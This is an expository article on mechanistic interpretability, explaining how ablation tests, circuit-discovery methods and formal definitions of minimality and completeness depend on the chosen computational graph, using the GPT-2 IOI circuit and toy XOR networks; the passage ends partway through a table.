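# How the Choice of Computational Graph Shapes Claims That a Circuit Is Minimal or Complete

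## Circuits, computational graphs and ablation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. They often do this by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They often also claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous, or complete, meaning that it includes everything that matters to the behaviour. Both claims depend on a computational graph, which represents the network's calculation as nodes (operations) and directed edges (each running from one node to another that uses its output). The same network can be represented by many different graphs, and a circuit that is minimal or complete in one may not be in another.

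Much of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the hope that knowledge of a model's internals will help people detect and control behaviour that tests of its outputs can miss, such as deception. An engineer who wants to switch off a harmful behaviour needs to know whether the circuit they have found includes every part of the model that contributes to it.

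### From transformer to graph

Nearly all circuit research on language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and today's AI assistants. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most later work uses. Each token position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's vector. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. At the end, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

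Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys from the same and earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head adds to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Standard code runs all the heads of a layer together as one large matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the result equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate component.

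Because every component adds to the same stream, the input to any one of them is a sum of everything that came before. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_{i−1}),

where y_0 is the token's starting vector, f_i is the computation that component i performs, and y_i is its output. Each term in the sum becomes an edge. A head in the second layer therefore has a direct edge to a head in the ninth, although the running model never computes that connection separately. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and have no edges between them.

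GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP block. The 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, input and logits make 158 nodes. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) gives this graph roughly 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Counting them as a single input would give fewer than 12,000 edges for the same model.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

To test a circuit, researchers ablate its complement, which is everything removable in the graph that is not in the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives. Ablating a component means replacing its output with one that no longer carries information about the prompt. The output is replaced rather than deleted because later components need some input from it. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation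 uses its output on a different prompt, usually one that differs only in a detail that changes the answer. The same circuit can pass the test with one kind of replacement and fail with another.

Faithfulness measures how closely the network with the complement ablated matches the full network on the task. A common yardstick for the task itself is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, turn it into a score:

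f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m(N) is the logit difference of the full network, m(C) that of the circuit alone, and m(∅) that of the network with every removable part ablated. Suppose the logit difference in favor of the right name is 4.0 for the full network, 3.3 for the circuit, and 0.5 for the fully ablated network. The circuit then scores (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the full network have the same logit difference. Scores above 1 are possible because some components reduce the logit difference, so a circuit without them can have a larger one than the full network.

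Other researchers compare the two runs using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It reflects changes anywhere in the predicted distribution, including those that leave the gap between two chosen names unchanged.

### The indirect object identification circuit

In the field's standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence about two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time,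 with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only what it sends directly to the logits, using its value on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. They then measured how far the logit difference fell. It fell most for three late heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers next looked for the heads that shape the queries of those three, and continued towards the input, ending with 26 heads in seven groups.

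| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
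| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are off |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. To their surprise, backup heads had taken over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses, but did not establish the cause.

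Because a head matters to the circuit only at certain token positions, Wang and colleagues drew their graph with one node for each pair of head and position. The circuit takes up 1.1% of those pairs. When they mean-ablated all the others, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. (This is a plain ratio, without the subtraction of a fully ablated baseline in the formula above.) That is high for the field. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, though that is not quite the same quantity. Wang and colleagues obtained the 87% by ablating only attention heads and leaving every MLP block running. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

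The 87% score was also not enough to show that these were the right 26 heads. A circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within about 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. Testing only for faithfulness would therefore favor the smaller circuit, even though it omits heads that have been shown to take over when others fail. For this reason, Wang and colleagues added tests of completeness and minimality. Their circuit did better than the 13-head version on most of the completeness tests, but both failed the hardest one.

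GPT-2 small is far smaller than current models, but researchers continue to use it because so much is known about it. Mueller and colleagues call IOI one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, and new methods are still tried on it first. Khadka trained a circuit-finding system partly on IOI prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

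### Automated discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that such studies follow the same three steps. The researchers pick a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a metric; decide how finely to divide the network into a graph; and ablate parts of the graph until only the necessary ones remain. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm, ACDC, that works back from the output towards the input, testing the removal of one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had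 found by hand. The result can depend on the threshold, and in one of their experiments it depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

Testing every edge separately takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. Attribution methods replace the tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge by

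(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where e_clean and e_corr are the signals on the edge for the original and the altered prompt, and the last factor is the gradient of the task metric L with respect to that signal. The product approximates how much L would change if one swapped the signals. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for all edges at once, and the analyst keeps the top k. The approximation can be poor. In a small model trained on code, the scores correlated only weakly with the true effects of ablation (R² = 0.27). Averaged over three tasks, the method still recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, which is some comfort, although those circuits are themselves imperfect.

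Mask learning treats the choice of edges as an optimisation problem. Bhaskar and colleagues assign each edge a number between 0 and 1 that blends its original signal with the ablated one. They adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, rewarding agreement with the full model and penalising the number of edges in use, then round each number to either keep or drop its edge. Because the edges change together, the method can account for how they interact, unlike scores computed one edge at a time. On IOI with many templates, it found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's with 2.65 times fewer edges.

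Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask learning did best on their benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contribution is unstable. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune edges across twelve behaviours, and the policy also found circuits for behaviours it was not trained on.

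Better search does not remove the weakness that the 13-head circuit exposed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods from 30 random starting points per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out tests, so selecting by that score would have rejected the better circuit even though the method had found it.

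### What the network leaves open

All of these methods search within a graph that someone has already chosen. Conmy and colleagues note that the connections between nodes must be true to the model's computation, but that this requirement "does not fully specify" the connections. Khadka calls the size of the nodes "a modelling choice". The published graphs of GPT-2 small differ in these respects. Wang and colleagues gave each head a separate node at every token position and removed nodes. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions, split each head's inputs and removed edges. In their graph, the hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 edges. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, pruned down to individual neurons and found that many neurons could be removed from components that coarser methods keep, with negligible effect on the task.

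The weights of GPT-2 small determine its output for every prompt, and all of these graphs are compatible with those weights. Yet a circuit can contain nothing superfluous when its smallest parts are heads, and a great deal when they are neurons. This raises the question of whether "minimal" and "complete" describe the network or only one graph of it.

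## How "complete" and "minimal" are defined

Researchers define "complete" and "minimal" in several ways, and a circuit can meet one definition of either word but not another. Most of the definitions use a score F(C), which measures how well the network does a task when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. These definitions differ in which ablated versions of the network they compare.

### Three criteria for the IOI circuit

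Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging their IOI circuit. In the formulas, M is the full model, and C ∖ K is the circuit with a set K of its own nodes also ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every set K of nodes in C.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is a set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

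A complete circuit is faithful, and its score also stays close to the model's when the same nodes are removed from both. This property is best called knockout completeness, to distinguish it from a competing definition below. In a minimal circuit, removing any node changes the score, either in the intact circuit or after some other nodes have been removed.

Wang and colleagues explain the formulas with a model that contains two identical chains of nodes, C1 and C2, and succeeds if either chain works. C1 alone is faithful, but it is not knockout-complete, because ablating all of C1 makes the circuit fail while the full model still succeeds through C2. The two chains together are knockout-complete. The minimality formula needs the set K because removing one node of C1 from this combined circuit has no effect while C2 still works. The node's contribution can be measured only after C2 is removed.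 If minimality simply required that removing any single node lower performance, no circuit in this model would be both complete and minimal.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test knockout completeness only on a sample. They tried ten random sets K, then each group of heads in turn, and the gap between circuit and model stayed small. They also built sets greedily, at each step drawing ten random heads from those left in the circuit and adding to K the one whose removal changed the score most. Some of these greedy sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One greedy set had only four heads: a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Most of the greedy sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Because the definition covers every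 K, one large gap shows that the circuit is incomplete.

The circuit did better on minimality. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set K such that, with K ablated, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. K was usually the rest of the head's own group. For example, with the other two duplicate token heads ablated, removing the last one cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the backup name movers, removing the head cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only with many other heads already ablated.

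Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, used a toy model to show some odd consequences of the formulas. One node, A, does the whole task. The other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel in the final sum. With zero ablation, the circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, since removing either constant alone changes the sum. So is the circuit containing only A. The circuit of A and the +1 node is unfaithful, and therefore incomplete, because the completeness formula reduces to faithfulness when K is empty. Removing the +1 node makes it complete. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should consider groups of nodes as well as single ones.

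### Complement completeness

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure completeness differently, following earlier work by Marks and colleagues. They ablate the whole circuit, keep everything else running, and check that the behaviour has gone:

completeness(C) = (m(M ∖ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness is calculated with the faithfulness formula, but with the circuit replaced by its complement, the network without the circuit. A perfect completeness score is 0, which means that the complement does no better than a network with every removable part ablated. A perfect faithfulness score is 1. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that came close to both scores.

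Complement completeness is weaker than knockout completeness and takes much less computation to test, since it needs one ablation instead of one for every subset. Setting K equal to C in the knockout formula compares an empty circuit with the model minus C, which is the same comparison Arora and colleagues make. A knockout-complete circuit must therefore have a complement completeness score near 0, but a score of 0 does not guarantee knockout completeness.

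A model with three nodes, A, B1 and B2, shows the difference. It scores 1 if A works together with at least one of the other two, and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complement completeness score | Knockout-complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | Yes | 0 (perfect) | Yes |
| A, B1 | Yes | 0 (perfect) | No |
| A | No | 0 (perfect) | No |
| B1 | No | 1 (worst) | No |

The circuit of A and B1 is faithful, and ablating it stops the behaviour because B2 has no effect without A, so it scores a perfect 0 by the standard of Arora and colleagues. But ablating only B1 breaks the circuit, while the full model still produces the behaviour through B2, a backup that the circuit leaves out. Node A alone also scores 0, because ablating a single bottleneck is enough to stop the behaviour. A good complement completeness score therefore shows that the behaviour depends on something in the circuit,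 but not that the circuit includes everything that can contribute.

The "completeness score" of an attribution graph, a circuit diagram built from learned features, defines completeness in yet another way. It is roughly the share of the input to the graph's nodes that the graph accounts for.

### Four strengths of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality that other researchers often conflate. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). All four require a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, which the analyst can choose. Unlike the definition of minimality used for the IOI circuit, none of them involves a set K of nodes that are already missing.

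Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four with a small network that takes two bits, x1 and x2. It combines its nodes with the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Two equal bits therefore cancel to 0. The network has six nodes:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 is always 0, the output equals x2. Ablating a node sets it to 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for every input.

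The network is small enough to list every faithful circuit. Including v6 never affects whether a circuit is faithful, so we can first list the circuits without it. If the circuit contains v1, the other nodes must cancel to 0, so v2 and v3 must appear together or not at all, and likewise v4 and v5. The faithful circuits with v1 are therefore {v1}, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} and {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. If the circuit lacks v1, x2 can come only from v4 or v5. The circuit must contain exactly one of them, since two would cancel, and exactly one of v2 and v3 to remove the unwanted x1. The faithful circuits without v1 are therefore {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. Each of these eight circuits can also include v6, so 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful.

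| Strength | What a faithful circuit must also satisfy | Circuits in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular element breaks it | All 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single element breaks it | The 8 without v6 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any non-empty set of elements breaks it | {v1} and the 4 pairs |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer elements | {v1} |

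The network has exactly five subset-minimal circuits. Three of the eight circuits without v6 are not subset-minimal because they contain {v1}, which is faithful by itself. The pairs are subset-minimal because a single node from a pair outputs x1 or x1 ⊕ x2, not x2. Hadad and colleagues present {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition, it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of its five nodes changes the output for some input. The circuits that are only quasi-minimal are the ones that contain v6.

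Tests of completeness cannot distinguish the five circuits. Ablating a set K in this network only removes the terms in K from the XOR, so a circuit that matches the network's output before the ablation still matches it afterwards, whatever K is. Every faithful circuit here is therefore knockout-complete and also has a perfect complement completeness score. The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no nodes and describe different computations, since {v1} reads x2 directly and {v2, v4} recovers it from x1 ⊕ x2 by cancelling x1. Both are faithful, complete in both senses and subset-minimal. They differ only in cardinal minimality, which {v1} satisfies and {v2, v4} does not, because {v1} has one node instead of two.

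### Which search guarantees what

The amount of computation needed to find a circuit depends on how strong a guarantee the researcher wants. Binary search needs the least. It orders the elements, removes the first half, and tests whether the remaining circuit is still faithful. If it is, the search tries removing more elements; otherwise it tries removing fewer. It stops at a faithful circuit with one element known to be essential, which makes the circuit quasi-minimal. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, so searching the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 15 tests.

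A greedy search tries to remove each element once, so it needs one test per element, or 32,000 in the same graph. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC works this way. Repeating the search until a pass removes nothing guarantees local minimality. In the worst case, each pass removes only one element, which would take about half a billion tests for 32,000 edges.

These guarantees can be very weak. In the XOR network, binary search in the order v1 to v6 tries removing the first three nodes, then only v1. Both attempts fail, so it returns the whole network. That result is quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks it. The greedy search removes only v6, whatever order it uses and however many passes it makes, so it returns five nodes when one would be enough. To shrink the circuit further, it would have to remove two nodes at once, such as v2 and v3, which it never does. Hadad and colleagues prove that infinitely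 many networks have this problem.

The traps disappear if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding elements to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass then guarantees subset minimality. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Take an element of C that the smaller circuit lacks. When the pass tried to remove that element, the remaining elements still included the whole smaller circuit, so they were faithful by monotonicity. The pass would therefore have removed the element, and it could not be in C.

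Faithfulness is not monotone in the XOR network, where {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. Ablating v1 in the full network stops the behaviour, even though v2 and v4 are intact and could produce it. Ablating v3 and v5 as well restores it. Faithfulness is also not monotone in GPT-2 small, where the 13-head IOI circuit comes closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit that contains it. With a tolerance of 0.3 in the logit difference, only the smaller circuit would count as faithful.

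Hadad and colleagues found a stricter definition of faithfulness that is monotone under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as every slight alteration of a given image. This must hold for every combination of values that the ablated parts could take on inputs from a region at least as large. When an element is added to the circuit, it takes its true value for the current input. The smaller circuit already had to stay within δ when the element had that value, so the larger circuit is also faithful.

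The argument also assumes that when one part of the network takes its values from one input and another part from a different input, a single input could have produced the same combination. Redundancy breaks this assumption. In the XOR network, v2 and v3 always agree, so no input gives v2 = 0 and v3 = 1. The proof may therefore not apply to networks with duplicate parts, where minimality is hardest to establish.

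### Circuits and blocking sets

Monotonicity also connects circuits with blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of components whose ablation blocks every route to the behaviour. In the three-node model above, {A} and {B1, B2} are both blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, because otherwise it would still produce the behaviour after that set was ablated.

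Hadad and colleagues prove a duality between circuits and blocking sets. If faithfulness is monotone, a smallest set that contains at least one node from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit, and a smallest set that contains at least one node from every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. In the three-node model, taking one node from each of the blocking sets {A} and {B1, B2} gives {A, B1} or {A, B2}, the two smallest faithful circuits. A is the only node in every faithful circuit, so {A} is the smallest blocking set.

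One algorithm searches for the smallest faithful circuit by ablating each component alone, then every pair, then every triple, and recording which ablations break the behaviour. A solver then finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each recorded ablation. If that set is faithful, it is cardinally minimal, meaning that no faithful circuit has fewer components. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. The number of sets to test grows quickly with their size, but a network of 31 neurons has only 4,991 sets of up to three.

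Without monotonicity, a set whose ablation breaks the behaviour need not be a blocking set. Ablating v1 breaks the XOR network, but {v2, v4} is a faithful circuit that does not contain v1. Blocking every route requires ablating either {v1, v2, v3} or {v1, v4, v5}.

### Proofs instead of samples

Researchers usually check faithfulness on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used neural network verification, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They joined each network and its circuit into one larger network and had a verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. They compared the greedy search with and without proofs on small image networks. Each pair of figures in the table gives two averages, first for circuits that the search tested on samples and then for circuits that it verified.

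| Images | Removable parts | Circuit size | Circuits faithful throughout the region | Seconds per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 |

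Most of the circuits that passed on samples were unfaithful on some inputs close to those used to find them. The sampled search had discarded some parts that were needed for nearby inputs, so the verified circuits were slightly larger.

Faithfulness also depended on the ablation values. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful in only 33–63% of cases when the ablated parts could take any value from a continuous range. Verified circuits again stayed faithful in 100% of cases, at similar sizes. For the digits they were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

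In a further experiment on 50 digit images, Hadad and colleagues required faithfulness over both kinds of range and compared the searches. Binary search finished first, but its circuits were larger than those from the slower greedy search. In some runs, the greedy search's circuit matched the lower bound in size given by the blocking sets, so no smaller circuit existed.

These networks are much smaller than language models, and the largest had 72 removable parts. Verification still works poorly on transformers, but Hadad and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger models as verifiers improve.

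### How hard the problem is in general

Faster computers alone will not make strong guarantees easy to compute. Adolfi and colleagues analysed how the worst-case computation needed for circuit discovery grows with network size, using multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as nodes and zero ablation. For one input, deciding whether a faithful circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Requiring faithfulness on every possible input makes the problem harder still.

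Finding a circuit that is only approximately the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless widely held assumptions about computation are false. They also rule out efficient algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in proportional terms, and several methods that would be correct only with high probability. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

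Finding components to ablate is also hard. Deciding whether ablating some set of at most a given size changes the output for one input is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues also consider what they call a necessary circuit, a set that shares at least one component with every faithful circuit and is therefore a blocking set. Finding a small one is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the ablation problem.

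Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, since binary search finds them efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains both the successes and the failures of methods such as ACDC. These methods are well suited to finding a circuit with at least one essential part, but such a circuit can look convincing even if much of it is unnecessary. It is not yet known whether an efficient algorithm can find subset-minimal circuits of unrestricted size.

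Worst-case results do not rule out success on particular networks. Solvers for NP-complete problems often do well in practice, as the solver did in Hadad and colleagues' experiments. Trained networks could also have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Researchers can also test a finished circuit without proving anything about the search that found it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits that other researchers had used as benchmarks. Two are from transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known in advance. The other four are from trained models. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year are both in GPT-2 small. The remaining two are in much smaller transformers.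 One handles induction, the continuation of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and the other completes argument names in Python documentation.

The equivalence test is a strict version of faithfulness. It requires that, on a random prompt, the circuit be as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse, to within ten percentage points. All four trained circuits failed. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three outscored their models on 3% to 10%.

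The independence test is a strict form of complement completeness. It requires that, with the circuit ablated, the model's performance on a prompt be independent of the intact model's performance on that prompt. A circuit can fail even if ablating it makes average performance collapse, because the remaining performance may still vary with the intact model's across prompts. Among the trained circuits, only the induction circuit passed.

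To test whether a circuit is minimal, Shi and colleagues first measured what removing an irrelevant edge typically does. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score, repeating this thousands of times. An edge of the original circuit counts as necessary if removing it has more effect than 90% of these random removals, and the circuit fails if they find even one edge that falls short.

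| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The entry for Python documentation is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text counts the circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists it among the failures and reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from random ones. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy in the data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss one, and the induction circuit's data set had only 40 text sequences.

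Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Still, the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and ablating any of the four trained circuits did more harm than ablating the same number of random edges outside it.

### What every definition leaves open

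The IOI circuit passes Wang and colleagues' test for minimality but fails Shi and colleagues'. These results do not conflict, because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues removed heads, replaced them with averages and accepted any effect above 1%. Shi and colleagues removed edges, replaced their signals with those from another prompt and compared the effects with random ones. Under every definition in this section, an analyst who has fixed the task and its metric must still choose a threshold, a removal operation and a graph.

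What counts as "small", "large" or "broken" depends on the threshold. If Wang and colleagues had required an effect of 5% instead of 1%, five of the eight backup name movers would have failed with the same sets K. If Shi and colleagues had allowed a margin of 30 percentage points instead of 10 in the equivalence test, the IOI circuit would have passed. Hadad and colleagues' formally proven guarantees also depend on such a choice, since they hold for a particular tolerance δ.

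The removal operation determines what replaces a removed part's output. In Niels and Iván's toy model, the nodes that output +1 and −1 are both essential to the three-node circuit under zero ablation. Under mean ablation they are superfluous, because replacing a constant output with its mean leaves it unchanged. The removal operation can also shift the baseline of the complement completeness score. When Shi and colleagues replaced signals with those from another prompt, ablating only the IOI circuit took GPT-2 small further from its normal behaviour than ablating the whole model did. This did not happen with zero ablation.

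The graph determines which parts can be removed, and so what "any single element" and "fewer elements" refer to. In the XOR network, an analyst could merge v2 and v3 into one node, which would always output 0. The network would still compute the same function, but only one of its five subset-minimal circuits, {v1}, would remain.

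## Splitting and merging nodes

An analyst can split the nodes of a graph into parts, for example by dividing each attention head in GPT-2 small into its 64 neurons. The resulting finer graph is called a refinement. It may show that a circuit that looked minimal when its nodes were large contains small parts that it does not need. Splitting can also have the opposite effect, because a circuit with a superfluous node can become minimal when the analyst splits that node in two.

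### A superfluous node made of two essential ones

In Niels and Iván's toy model, node A does the task and the other two nodes output the constants −1 and +1, which cancel. The score is 1 if the final sum equals A's output and 0 otherwise. The circuit of all three nodes passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because removing any one node lowers the score from 1 to 0.

We can merge −1 and +1 into a single node, O, which always outputs 0, without changing the calculation. With O removed, the score is still 1 if A is present and 0 if A is absent. Removing O therefore has no effect, whichever set K of other nodes the analyst has already ablated, so O fails the test and the full circuit is not minimal.

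Niels and Iván consider this a fault in the definition, since splitting a node should never turn a wasteful circuit into a minimal one. An analyst could replace any superfluous node that outputs y with two nodes that output y + c and −c, without changing the calculation. If c is large enough to disrupt the task, both new nodes pass the minimality test under zero ablation. Mean ablation would show that the new nodes are superfluous if c were constant, but not if c varied with the prompt. Such a split would be artificial, but trained networks also contain parts that work against each other. In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers partly cancel the name movers.

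In another version of the toy model, Niels and Iván add a node Σ, which sums the outputs of −1 and +1 before the result joins A's output. With zero ablation, the scores are as follows.

| Ablated nodes | Final sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A − 1 + 1 = A | 1 |
| Σ | A | 1 |
| −1 | A + 1 | 0 |
| −1 and Σ | A | 1 |

Ablating Σ alone does not lower the score, so Niels and Iván conclude that the full circuit, which now has four nodes, is not minimal. Their conclusion is right for local minimality but wrong for Wang and colleagues' test. With K = {−1}, removing Σ also removes the stray +1 and raises the score from 0 to 1, so Σ passes. The other three nodes pass with K empty, so the whole circuit passes.

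Σ passes because the test counts a change in either direction. Removing Σ never lowers the score, whatever K is, so a test that counted only decreases would reject it. But such a test might also reject the negative name movers, which reduce the logit difference when the model is intact.

### Merging nodes in the XOR network

Merging can also change the number of minimal circuits. The XOR network of Hadad and colleagues outputs x2 and has six nodes: v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = 0. Its subset-minimal circuits are {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5.

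Merging v2 and v3 into a node u leaves only {v1}, because each of the four pairs relied on exactly one of v2 and v3 to remove an unwanted x1, and the analyst can no longer keep one without the other. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain v1.

Merging v1 and v2 produces a node p that outputs x2 ⊕ x1, the same as v4 and v5. To get x2, a circuit now needs an odd number of these three nodes, plus v3 to cancel the x1.

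| Graph | Faithful circuits | Subset-minimal circuits | Nodes in every faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 64 | {v1} and the 4 pairs | None |
| v2 and v3 merged into u | 8 of 32 | {v1} | v1 |
| v1 and v2 merged into p | 8 of 32 | {p, v3}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} | v3 |

In the original graph, no single node is necessary. An analyst using the second graph would conclude that the network reads x2 directly and needs v1. An analyst using the third would conclude that the network recovers x2 by cancelling x1 and needs v3.

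Merging also affects the greedy search, which stops at five nodes in the original graph because it never removes v2 and v3 together. If the analyst merges v2 and v3 into one node, the search can remove that node and stops at {v1, v4, v5}. If the analyst also merges v4 and v5, the search finds {v1}. The improvement depends on merging nodes that cancel each other, and an analyst would not usually know in advance which nodes do.

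### What carries over to a finer or coarser graph

Some claims about a circuit still hold when nodes are split or merged. A circuit can be drawn in both the coarse and the fine graph if it contains either all or none of each coarse node's parts. If ablating a coarse node also has the same effect as ablating all its parts, then every ablation in the coarse graph has an equivalent in the fine graph with the same score. The fine graph also allows ablations that remove only some of a coarse node's parts, so whether a claim carries over depends on which ablations its definition involves.

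| Property | Carries over from fine to coarse? | Carries over from coarse to fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes |
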